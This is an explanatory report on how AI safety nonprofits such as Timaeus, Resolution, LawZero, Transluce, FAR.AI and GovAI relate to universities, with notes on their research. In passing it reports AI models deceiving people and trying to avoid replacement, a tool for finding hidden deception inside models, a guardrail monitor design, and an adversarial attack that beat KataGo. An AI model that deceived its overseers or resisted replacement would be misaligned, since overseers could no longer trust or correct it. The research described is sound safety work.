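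The four had about $145,000, or about $36,000 each, before computing and travel costs. Most of it came from a grant through Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Ashgro, a charity that lets new projects use its legal status, handled the money. The founders' list of collaborators included Wei and five Melbourne doctoral students, so Timaeus could work with trained mathematicians without employing them.

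The founders listed the papers by Lau and Chen among the outputs they had contributed to, but later acknowledged that both were mostly or entirely finished before the launch. The original theory and the first estimates of λ were therefore Melbourne's work, done when Timaeus was at most a plan. Hoogland's recorded contribution to the Chen paper was discussion and feedback.

Timaeus contributed people to build and run larger experiments. By February 2024 it had six staff, including two research assistants, and had released a software package that let other researchers estimate λ for their own networks. It also reported that it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, had money only until October, and lacked senior researchers who could lead projects. A year later, it had eight staff and expected to grow to as many as 12. It had about $2.5 million for 2025, around 17 times its starting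 budget.

### From small networks to billions of parameters

Lau and Zach Furman, who became a research assistant at Timaeus, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are chains of simple multiplications. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived the exact λ for these networks, and the estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for image and language models in the revised paper. In an image classifier, training methods known to favor simpler solutions, such as taking larger steps, produced a lower λ and better accuracy on new images.

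In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the λ curve leveled off, then checked whether the model's behavior and internal structure had changed at the same points. They found changes that would have been hard to see from the loss curve alone. In the first stage the model learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth it built a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copies whatever came next.

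The same researchers found stages in the training of a 50,000-parameter network that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Repeated training runs went through similar stages. λ is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which the network has not reached in the middle of training, so estimates made then are better evidence of change than of λ's true value. The stages were not always sudden. The founders of Timaeus originally wrote of "phase transitions", a term borrowed from physics, but by early 2024 they preferred "developmental stages".

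George Wang, another of Timaeus's first research assistants, led a 2025 paper that estimated λ for one part of a network at a time. Murfet had described the basic technique in 2024. It freezes every parameter outside the chosen part and measures how freely those inside it can vary. Wang and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier text. They watched the heads develop separate functions, such as matching brackets, and specialize in code or ordinary prose. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for a spotlight.

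| Paper | Melbourne's part | Timaeus's part | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Original paper and estimator | Furman and Wang joined for the larger, revised version | Up to 100 million parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | Proofs and experiments, with one independent researcher | Discussion | 18 parameters |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Murfet's original idea and coordination | Led the coding | 50,000 and 3 million parameters |
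| Wang and colleagues | Murfet's earlier work on the technique | Wang led the paper | A small language model |

Wei's government award and Google gift supported the earlier work, and Timaeus paid its own staff. Carroll, a co-author of the paper on stages, was then an independent researcher funded by Lightspeed Grants, a fund for work on AI risk. Each side probably paid its own people, in which case the university did not have to pass a grant to Timaeus or charge overhead on it.

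By early 2025, Timaeus had reported using its tools on models with billions of parameters. Its researchers had feared that larger networks would need far more samples, but a few hundred often gave consistent results. They also borrowed methods from ordinary training to make the sampler easier to tune. Most of this work was engineering, which a mathematics department would have struggled to staff.

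Consistent estimates can still be wrong. No one knows the exact λ of a large language model, so nobody can check the estimates against it, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling method has no theoretical guarantee of converging on the right answer. In 2024 Murfet trusted changes in the estimates more than the values themselves. Reliable changes are enough to detect a new stage of training, but a safety test with a fixed threshold would need reliable values.

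### Joar Skalse's objection

The best-known criticism of SLT's relevance, *my criticism of singular learning theory* (Skalse, 2023), appeared within a month of Timaeus's launch. Skalse had attended a workshop on the theory that June and thought people in AI safety were expecting too much of it. Large networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways that would fail on new data, yet the solutions they learn usually work on new data too. Some supporters of SLT had suggested that the theory explained this, because Bayesian learning favors a low λ and a low λ means a simple solution.

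Skalse replied that a low λ is simple only relative to the way a model arranges its parameters. To show this, Skalse invented a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and most people would call the first one simpler. But the first needs five parameters to multiply to exactly 1, while the second constrains only θ₁ in this way. Skalse argued that x⁴ therefore has more freedom around it and a lower λ, so the model would tend toward the more complicated answer. SLT applies to this model as well as to neural networks, so it cannot by itself explain why neural networks do better.

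Murfet accepted that somebody could build a model with this property. Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how any model with so many parameters can work well on new data, but agreed that existing results were far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Murfet also conceded that some popular writing about SLT had misled readers. Another supporter argued that the polynomial was a special case, because its freedoms are the same everywhere, whereas a neural network gains extra ones when it learns a simpler function. Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that a low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this link is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems.

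Skalse was right about what the theorems prove. The objection is weaker against the research Timaeus later did, which used λ to find changes during training and then checked them by other means. Skalse thought SLT might well be useful for that.

A second criticism, which bears more directly on the step to billions of parameters, is that Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later forum post, says that with finite data the error could be very large, perhaps growing exponentially with the number of parameters. The good match in an 18-parameter network is little evidence either way about large networks. Murfet regards this as an experimental question, and so far the evidence from large models comes mainly from Timaeus.

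### Murfet's departure and what stayed in Melbourne

Murfet's MATS profile reads, "I left academia to direct research at Timaeus on AI safety." Murfet made the move in early 2025, giving up tenure. The profile gives no reason, but Murfet had described a change of heart to Filan the year before. Murfet had always seen mathematics as a slow, collective effort to understand the world, in which each person adds a small piece that might otherwise take decades to arrive. That motive weakens if machines will soon produce the same piece in seconds for a few cents of electricity. Murfet found it increasingly hard to continue with pure mathematics and had already turned to the theory of learning.

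This explanation does not involve salary, teaching or limits on outside work, so better terms at Melbourne might not have kept Murfet. Timaeus still made the decision easier because it could offer a full-time post on the same agenda, with colleagues Murfet already knew, at about the time its budget reached $2.5 million.

Less of the group remains in Melbourne than its early papers suggest. Wei moved to Monash University, which is also in Melbourne. The founders of Timaeus hoped to pilot a University of Melbourne course, "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", in late 2024, but it is unclear whether it ran. It is also unclear who took over Murfet's doctoral students. Some joint work continued, including a 2025 paper on the estimator by Hoogland and Hitchcock, presumably the Melbourne student Rohan Hitchcock.

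Carroll, a former student of Murfet's, found a post at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that works on responsible AI. Timaeus and the institute jointly fund the post, in which Carroll uses SLT to build tools for checking that AI systems are safe. The post kept Carroll in the field and in Australia, though outside the university system. The University of Sydney's program in late 2025 lasted six weeks, far too short to train a doctoral student.

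### Resolution

By early 2025 Timaeus was also working with UK AISI on two applications of SLT. One was meant to tell whether a model passes a test by memorizing answers or by understanding the task. The other concerned how far a thief could compress a model, which affects how easily they could copy it out of a company's computers. The collaboration led to Resolution, which Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and their colleague Marco Cozzi launched in June 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from its alignment team.

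They first called it Sequent, but discovered that a friend had started a company with that name about a month earlier. Two weeks after the launch, they renamed it Resolution, partly after the resolution of singularities, the geometric technique behind Watanabe's proofs.

The founders of Resolution argued that theory needed a large organization because no existing theory nonprofit, including their own, had yet changed how companies train the most advanced models. They also argued that different theories could fill each other's gaps. For example, SLT might show when to intervene during training, but not what behavior to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, might supply that. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate organizations that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times.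 A large organization can also share the cost of security, attract more money, and pay for engineering on a scale that small nonprofits would struggle to match.

These are reasons for being large, and the founders did not test them against an alternative such as a network of small groups with shared engineers. There were also personal reasons. Irving left the institute and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, according to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*. Resolution has its main office there, in Berkeley, and other researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

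Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. A handful of research directors control their own teams' direction, culture and hiring, and report to Irving. They resemble professors who run laboratories, but without tenure or doctoral students. After the launch, five researchers joined to continue the theoretical work on agents that MIRI once led. They included Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both known for that work. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution, and worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI systems more capable. The team evidently has some independence, since it could publish these doubts on joining.

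Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, arranged in six weeks, was more than the $100 million to $150 million the founders had hoped to raise at first. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million is conditional. The full grant is 64 times Timaeus's funding for 2025, though it may have to last several years. If 60 staff cost a hypothetical $400,000 each a year, the base grant would cover them for about four and a half years, with nothing left for computing.

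It is unclear whether Timaeus still exists as a legal body. It started under Ashgro's legal status, so it may never have become a separate charity. Three of its four original leaders are among Resolution's founders, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. Resolution has probably absorbed Timaeus as a research organization, even if its name still appears on the Gradient Institute post and some papers.

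### Outgrown by its research, or lost to Melbourne?

On one reading, the arrangement succeeded and its members outgrew it. The university supplied years of work on unfashionable theory, a statistician and several doctoral students. Timaeus supplied programmers and, eventually, enough money to run the methods on large models. Neither could easily have done the other's part. Conferences accepted the papers, and a funder that had good reason to examine the results gave the same people a far larger grant. That grant also reflects Irving's reputation and the funder's rapid growth, so it is weaker evidence for SLT than its size suggests.

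The less flattering reading is that a university lost a research group through Timaeus. Within 18 months of Timaeus's launch, Melbourne no longer had a tenured professor who could supervise students in a subject that hardly anyone else taught. Lau, Chen and Carroll all learned the subject at Melbourne, but a student who wanted to follow them there would now need another supervisor. Resolution does not yet replace that training, although its new agents team hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later.

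The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the research program and the other concerns the university. The evidence suggests that the research program succeeded, since the estimator was applied to models far larger than Murfet had thought possible. But by early 2025 Timaeus hoped to show concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months, and in June 2026 Resolution's founders wrote that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how companies build leading models. The university seems to have lost out, though perhaps not because of Timaeus. Murfet's interest in pure mathematics was fading before Timaeus existed, and an AI company might have made him an offer if Timaeus had not.

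The outcome for students could still change. Resolution's base grant includes a small budget to support alignment research elsewhere, which could pay for doctoral places with Wei at Monash or for a new post at Melbourne. The founders have not announced any such plan. Even with the money, Melbourne would have to appoint someone who knows the theory well enough to teach it.

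## Nonprofits founded by professors and by former students

Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post to work full time at Timaeus. Other professors have founded nonprofits and stayed at their universities, including Yoshua Bengio, who started LawZero, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded Transluce. Both can still supervise students, but neither can give a nonprofit all of his time. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety began with recent doctoral graduates of UC Berkeley, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used to be part of Oxford. These three organizations have much looser connections to universities.

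| Nonprofit | Independent since | Founder's academic post | Other ties to universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | June 2025 | Bengio is a full professor in Montreal | Shares a building and a board member with the institute Mila |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley | Its co-founder has held a research post at MIT |
| FAR.AI | July 2022 | None since the founder's doctorate | Runs a shared office in Berkeley |
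| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | None since the founder's doctorate | Lends computing to outside researchers |
| GovAI | 2021 | The founder left Oxford for DeepMind | Works with people employed at universities |

### LawZero's theory and its money

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). The work was first based at Mila, a nonprofit AI institute that Bengio had founded. Mila was already a hybrid, having grown out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. LawZero launched separately in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers (LawZero, 2025) and roughly $30 million (Axios, *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). LawZero named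 five donors, including Open Philanthropy.

Bengio explained in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial goals, after experiments in which AI models had deceived people and tried to avoid replacement. He did not blame the university. In a June 2026 interview on CEO Interviews, he said that professors make a decent living and that academia had let him work for a mission he believed in. His reasons for wanting a nonprofit are clearer from the research.

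LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is a predictor with no goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would learn from mostly the same text, but with labels that separate established facts, such as a proved theorem or a program's output, from records of what somebody said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model has to explain why they wrote it, and a widespread false belief is a better explanation than a flat Earth. The model can then give a probability for any claim. Someone running a less trustworthy AI system could use it as a guardrail and block any action for which

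P(harm | action) > t,

where t is the highest risk that society is willing to accept. If t were 0.1 percent, for example, the guardrail would block an action with a 1 percent chance of causing harm.

Bengio has worked out mathematical conditions that would make such a predictor honest. One of them, "consequence invariance", requires that training depend only on how well the model explains past data, and never on the effects of its predictions. A model rewarded during training for future accuracy might learn to lie now to make the world easier to predict later.

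The guarantee applies only to a model trained this way from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at the size of the leading models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that LawZero would instead start with two cheaper experiments. It would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also retrain larger existing models, which gives up the guarantee but could show whether the training makes them more honest without making them less capable. Most of the openly available models that LawZero has tried to retrain got worse at standard tests after any retraining at all, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether Scientist AI training does any damage of its own.

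Academic groups already train models of the size used in the first experiment, so a university could have supported the theory and some of the testing. But Bengio also wanted to move quickly. In the same interview, which Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio asked for more research engineers and more computing power, and a nonprofit can hire engineers and buy computing more easily than a university can. Critics of the project doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, or expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter.

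By April 2026, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It will use the money to open a Berlin office and obtain computing capacity in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, LawZero can approve its own staff positions.

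The new funding conflicts somewhat with LawZero's reason for becoming a nonprofit, which was to protect its research from market and government pressure. Canada's AI minister described the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", so the government apparently has its own aims. Bengio has argued that several governments should fund the most advanced AI together so that none of them can control it alone, and by that reasoning two governments are safer than one. LawZero also faces some market pressure, unlike a professor working on the same theory at a university, who would not need a product. Patriquin reports that LawZero is developing products to sell, though its managers have not decided what they will be.

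### How Bengio divides his time

Yoshua Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025, before he launched LawZero, because his work on AI safety needed "a great deal of my time" (Mila, 2025). He kept his professorship and continued to supervise dozens of master's and doctoral students. In late 2026 his website still listed him as a full professor, as well as LawZero's scientific director and an adviser to Mila.

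Bengio told Wiblin that, apart from policy, he spent "basically all the time" on Scientist AI. The policy work is substantial, since he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help to write, and has addressed the UN Security Council. He must also spend time supervising students. If "dozens" means 24 and each gets half an hour a week, that is 12 hours a week. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if many of the students work on Scientist AI, so that the same meeting counts as supervision and as research for LawZero. Stanford would normally forbid that overlap.

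Neither Bengio nor his university appears to have published how his hours or salary are divided, so it is unclear whether he has a joint appointment in the strict sense.

LawZero dealt with the shortage of time by splitting its top job. Sam Ramadori, who previously ran a company that uses AI to manage buildings, is co-president and executive director, while Bengio leads the science, according to LawZero. Ramadori handles growth and operations, including approaching the Canadian government for money. The split makes sense because a founder can delegate only some of the work, such as fundraising, hiring and contracts. A university cannot transfer a professor's right to supervise doctoral students to a nonprofit's manager, and scientific credit stays with the people who do the research.

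Scientific decisions are harder to delegate. When an experiment fails, the engineers need to know whether to fix the code, change the experiment or question the theorem. A director who is teaching or traveling that week may take days to answer while 40 people wait. An organization whose founder remains a professor can have students, credit and a full-time manager but still lack a full-time scientific director. LawZero has senior research staff who can make many of these decisions, but the theory is largely Bengio's.

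### Transluce

Steinhardt launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, who has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT. Transluce builds open tools for examining AI models. In their launch letter, the founders described a tool that would let users search for cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but do not show in its output. The project is less theoretical than Bengio's, and it requires building software that many people can rely on, which is a poor fit for a doctoral thesis.

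The founders' case to donors also depends on staff and speed. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* says that donations help Transluce attract senior technical people, make longer-term bets and put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. A Berkeley laboratory could make long-term bets too, but it would struggle to pay senior engineers. Built In SF's job listing *Transluce* says the nonprofit has 20 employees and advertises for a head of engineering.

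Steinhardt probably still holds his Berkeley post in 2026. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, which cannot be older than LawZero's launch in June 2025, says that he "also runs a leading AI research group at UC Berkeley". MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls him an assistant professor, and SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*, a conference profile, calls him an associate professor, which suggests that Berkeley promoted him, though neither profile has a date. These short biographies are weak evidence of how active his group is.

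They do not show how Steinhardt divides his time. The University of California allows a full-time professor 39 days of outside work a year, which hardly seems enough to run a 20-person laboratory, even with unpaid summer months added. He may have taken leave, reduced his appointment or obtained an exception, and these would affect his students very differently. For example, a professor on a 49 percent appointment can supervise a few students for years, while one on full leave may have to hand them over.

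LawZero's professor leads the science while somebody else manages, whereas Transluce's professor is chief executive and Schwettmann is chief scientist. Transluce is therefore managed by someone who also has a research group on campus. A full-time chief scientist may help the engineers more than a full-time manager would, but Schwettmann may have a second job too. MIT News describes her as an MIT research scientist who co-founded Transluce, and MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann* mentions a post in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Both descriptions are undated, and the post may have ended or become nominal.

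Another professor has reduced the conflict by taking leave. Jacob Tsimerman, who leads the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, was already on leave from the University of Toronto when he took the job. His leave lets him work full-time as the institute's scientific director for now, but he will eventually have to return to the university, resign or negotiate something in between.

### FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety

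Adam Gleave was a doctoral student of Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and belonged to CHAI. An Open Philanthropy fellowship helped pay for the doctorate, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI with Karl Berzins in July 2022 and is still its chief executive. FAR.AI was meant for research agendas too large for one person, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a late 2023 update. By then it had 12 staff and had produced 13 academic papers, so its researchers could evidently earn scientific credit without a university's backing.

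FAR.AI has since moved further from academic work. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* describes four steps: doing in-house research, using events and grants to interest other researchers, testing the best ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, and persuading AI companies and governments to adopt those ideas. A university group could do the first two, but would find it hard to pay for the third. FAR.AI's description of itself mentions no university partner. Its most visible link to Berkeley is a shared office there for AI safety researchers, which makes it easy to meet academics but gives FAR.AI no right to supervise their students.

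Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022, the year he finished a Berkeley doctorate with Steinhardt as one of his supervisors. The center's clearest continuing tie to universities is the computing cluster it opens to outside safety researchers. This tie does not depend on anyone holding two jobs, and it gives the center no say over what a department teaches or whom it admits.

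Founders like Gleave and Hendrycks avoid most of the problems of divided time. They have no professorship to keep and no students to leave behind, so they can work full time from the first day. Their departure also does little harm to the university. Doctoral students leave when they graduate, and a department seldom hires its own, so Berkeley lost no current supervisor, though academia lost two possible future professors. The drawback appears later, when the nonprofit needs trained researchers. FAR.AI can hire people with doctorates or mentor visitors, but it cannot award doctorates.

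### GovAI's separation from Oxford

GovAI studies AI policy, not alignment, but it has published the clearest public account of a university refusing to share a director. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. It succeeded smaller groups at Oxford and Yale. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to GovAI, Oxford said he could not hold both jobs and that GovAI's affiliation depended on his appointment. GovAI then became an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe planned to continue as one of its leaders.

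GovAI studied how governments might regulate companies such as DeepMind, so an Oxford center led by a DeepMind employee would have had an obvious conflict of interest. Oxford could reasonably have objected on those grounds, whether or not that was its real reason. The same objection applied after GovAI left the university, and GovAI's leaders responded by planning a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and by asking people to withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict. Because the second job was at a company, the case doesn't show that Oxford would have refused a shared post with a charity.

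Dafoe's job prompted the separation but was probably not the only cause. GovAI's leaders had already considered a nonprofit because it would involve much less administration, and most of the people in their network worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The Future of Humanity Institute was also under a hiring freeze by then, so GovAI would have had little room to grow if it had stayed.

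Independence let GovAI grow. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $770,000 from two other funders, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About 80 percent of this money came from one donor, a smaller share than at CHAI but still a large one. Longterm Wiki puts GovAI's staff at 40 to 45 in 2025, about as many as the entire Future of Humanity Institute had at its peak. The institute closed in 2024, while GovAI continues under Ben Garfinkel, who had worked with Dafoe at Oxford.

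### Which ties have lasted

Few of these arrangements have been running long enough to judge. LawZero, which launched in June 2025, is less than two years old. Steinhardt has probably worked at both Berkeley and Transluce for just over two years. Murfet kept his Melbourne post for less than 18 months after Timaeus launched. GovAI spent three years inside Oxford, and its affiliation ended with Dafoe's appointment.

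The ties that ended had depended heavily on one person's job. GovAI expected several other Oxford researchers, including Garfinkel and Toby Ord, to stay involved if the university approved, but the formal affiliation could not continue without Dafoe's appointment. When Murfet left Melbourne, Timaeus no longer had a research director on the faculty there, though some joint work continued. Transluce's tie to Berkeley looks vulnerable in the same way, since no public agreement connects them apart from Steinhardt's post.

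LawZero has connections to Mila that could outlast Bengio's professorship, although his doctoral students would need a new supervisor. It occupies part of Mila's headquarters, and Mila is its operating partner, which probably means that Mila supplies administrative services. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, joined the LawZero board in January 2026, according to LawZero. Because she has duties to both organizations, she has a conflict of interest whenever they negotiate rent or services, and would normally have to leave that decision to the other directors.

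LawZero's *Team* page lists professors at Toronto and Stanford, two more at universities in Montreal, and a postdoc at Berkeley. All of them are listed by their outside job titles, so most are probably advisers or part-time collaborators. CHAI used affiliated professors in much the same way and had little claim on their time.

Mila seems to have coped well with Bengio's reduced involvement. Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, became interim scientific director on the day Bengio stepped down, and Mila appointed Hugo Larochelle to the permanent post about six months later. Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* puts its community at more than 1,500 people, but that figure covers every kind of AI research and could hide a loss of alignment researchers to LawZero. BetaKit reports that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, and at least one senior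 manager moved from Mila to LawZero in late 2025. Both organizations gain if the researchers keep supervising students at Mila, but if they stop, Montreal will have repeated Melbourne's experience on a larger scale.

Bengio's example is also a poor guide for most professors. He is the most cited living scientist, and two governments were willing to finance his idea. An ordinary associate professor could not expect a university to tolerate the same arrangement, or an experienced chief executive to run the nonprofit.

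Failed attempts are much harder to find. A professor who spends a year looking for donors and then returns to teaching may leave no record except a line on a CV. GovAI's break with Oxford is on record because GovAI survived and had to tell its supporters what had happened. If ten professors had tried to start alignment nonprofits while keeping their chairs, and eight had given up before hiring anyone, LawZero and Transluce would look the same as they do now. Funders are best placed to count the failures because they have the applications. Coefficient Giving could publish how many of the professors who asked it for money to start a nonprofit in, say, 2022 to 2024, including those it turned down, had both a nonprofit and a university post two years later.

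## What author lists show about joint projects

University and nonprofit researchers write alignment papers together, and some of those papers record who did what. Few follow the expected division of work, with professors supplying the theorems and a nonprofit supplying the engineers. In the papers below, nonprofit staff proved theorems and a university researcher invented a key algorithm. None of the papers proves that either side needed the other.

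### How to read an author list

The method is to note where each paper's authors worked during the research and read any statement of contributions to find out who supplied the theorems, experiments and computing. The sample has 11 papers. Daniel Murfet is an author of seven: the five from 2025 and 2026 in ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, and two preprints. Two more come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, and two from FAR.AI and its university partners. Because the sample consists of known collaborations and papers that followed them, it can't be used to estimate the share of joint papers in the whole field.

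Affiliations can be out of date by the time a paper appears. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) lists Resolution as the employer of three authors, but three of the team were at Timaeus during most of the work. Publication dates can also mislead. Lau and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference in 2025, two years after the first preprint. Author lists also change between versions. *Structural Inference*, one of Murfet's papers, has four authors in the reference list of *Patterning* (2026) but five in the version published at the ICLR conference.

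An author list doesn't show how much each person did. A senior professor may have given months of advice or attended one meeting, and a courtesy author may have done almost nothing. Other people contribute without becoming authors. Rohan Hitchcock, for example, appears only in the acknowledgments of the Turing machine paper, for helping with sampling methods.

AI systems now do some of the work as well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used AI to develop ideas and run experiments under the researchers' supervision. A mathematician who can work this way may not need a nonprofit's engineer, but the author list would look the same as if the mathematician had written all the code.

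The most serious flaw is that author lists leave out failed collaborations, which seldom produce papers.

### Murfet's papers in 2025 and 2026

The table counts the authors known to have been at the University of Melbourne when they did the work. It leaves out one of the seven papers, a 29-author survey of open problems.

| Subject | First public version | Published | Authors known to be at Melbourne |
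|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the learning coefficient | 2023 | 2025 | 3 of 5 |
| Stages of training | 2024 | 2025 | 2 of 6 |
| Attention heads | 2024 | 2025 | 1 of 5 |
| Structural inference | 2025 | 2026 | 0 or 1 of 5 |
| Embryology of a language model | August 2025 | Preprint | 0 of 4 |
| Turing machines | September 2026 | Preprint | 1 of 4 |

The author lists show a shift from the university to the nonprofit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, August 2025) lists all four authors, including Murfet, at Timaeus. The structural inference paper is harder to classify because its first version came out within months of Murfet's move.

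Murfet's change of employer explains only part of the decline. Excluding Murfet, the number of Melbourne authors falls from two to one to none across the first three papers, all public before Murfet left the university in early 2025. Timaeus's staff were therefore already doing most of the work on the third paper while their research director was still a professor.

The last paper is a partial exception. Rumi Salazar, a joint first author, was at Melbourne on a university research scholarship, so the university still had at least one researcher working with Murfet about 18 months after the resignation. The paper does not show who supervised Salazar.

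The sample misses some of the collaboration. *Patterning* cites two other 2026 papers by Murfet that ML Anthology does not list, and Melbourne researchers may have worked with Timaeus on papers that Murfet did not co-write.

### Heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center

ARC's researchers want to estimate what a neural network will do without running it on huge numbers of inputs. Ordinary testing works badly for rare failures, because finding one that occurs once in a billion inputs takes about a billion tests on average. ARC studies heuristic arguments, which give a reasonable estimate where a proof is infeasible. For example, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers in that range should contain about 1,000 primes. Proving that they contain between 500 and 2,000 might require an impossibly long calculation.

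*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defined a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. Nobody has yet built a satisfactory general one. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked what rules such an estimator should satisfy.

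Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, the estimator should use 4.5 for each digit, which gives 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given that the first digit is 5, it should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given all 20 digits, it should return the exact answer, 78.

Christiano and colleagues proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, then

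G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator that knows only the first digit should expect its estimate to be 90.5 after it learns the second digit. If it expected a higher number, it should already have raised its estimate.

This rule is awkward to apply because the estimator has to make estimates about itself. The team therefore tried a more concrete test, in which the estimator's errors had to average zero over many similar expressions and be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. One discouraging result was a proof that, for a problem about the average product of several related random numbers, finding even a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

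Their second problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. One estimator passed the test but sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

Four of the paper's five authors did the work at ARC, and the fifth, Andrea Lincoln, was at Boston University. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the list does not show who proved the hardness result or whether ARC needed Lincoln's help to prove it. The paper was mostly theory, so it is not an example of a professor borrowing a nonprofit's engineers.

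ARC can evidently combine theory and experiments without a university partner. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, all of whom were at ARC. They studied simple neural networks with random, untrained weights and estimated each network's average output from its weights. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, their best method reaches a sufficiently small error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width in neurons. Ordinary sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, their methods were in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling. The methods' advantage grew as the events they were estimating became rarer.

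Classifying these authors by employer hides some of what universities contributed. Eric Neyman, an ARC author of the 2024 paper, had continued the work on heuristic estimators in a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Author lists also don't show influence through citations. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), for instance, takes up a conjecture from ARC's blog.

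### Beating a superhuman Go program

FAR.AI's work on the board game Go has a much better record of who did what. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing against a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run board positions through KataGo's network, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

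The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. Amateur players could beat the adversary, so it had not become good at Go in general. Kellin Pelrine, an author and Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

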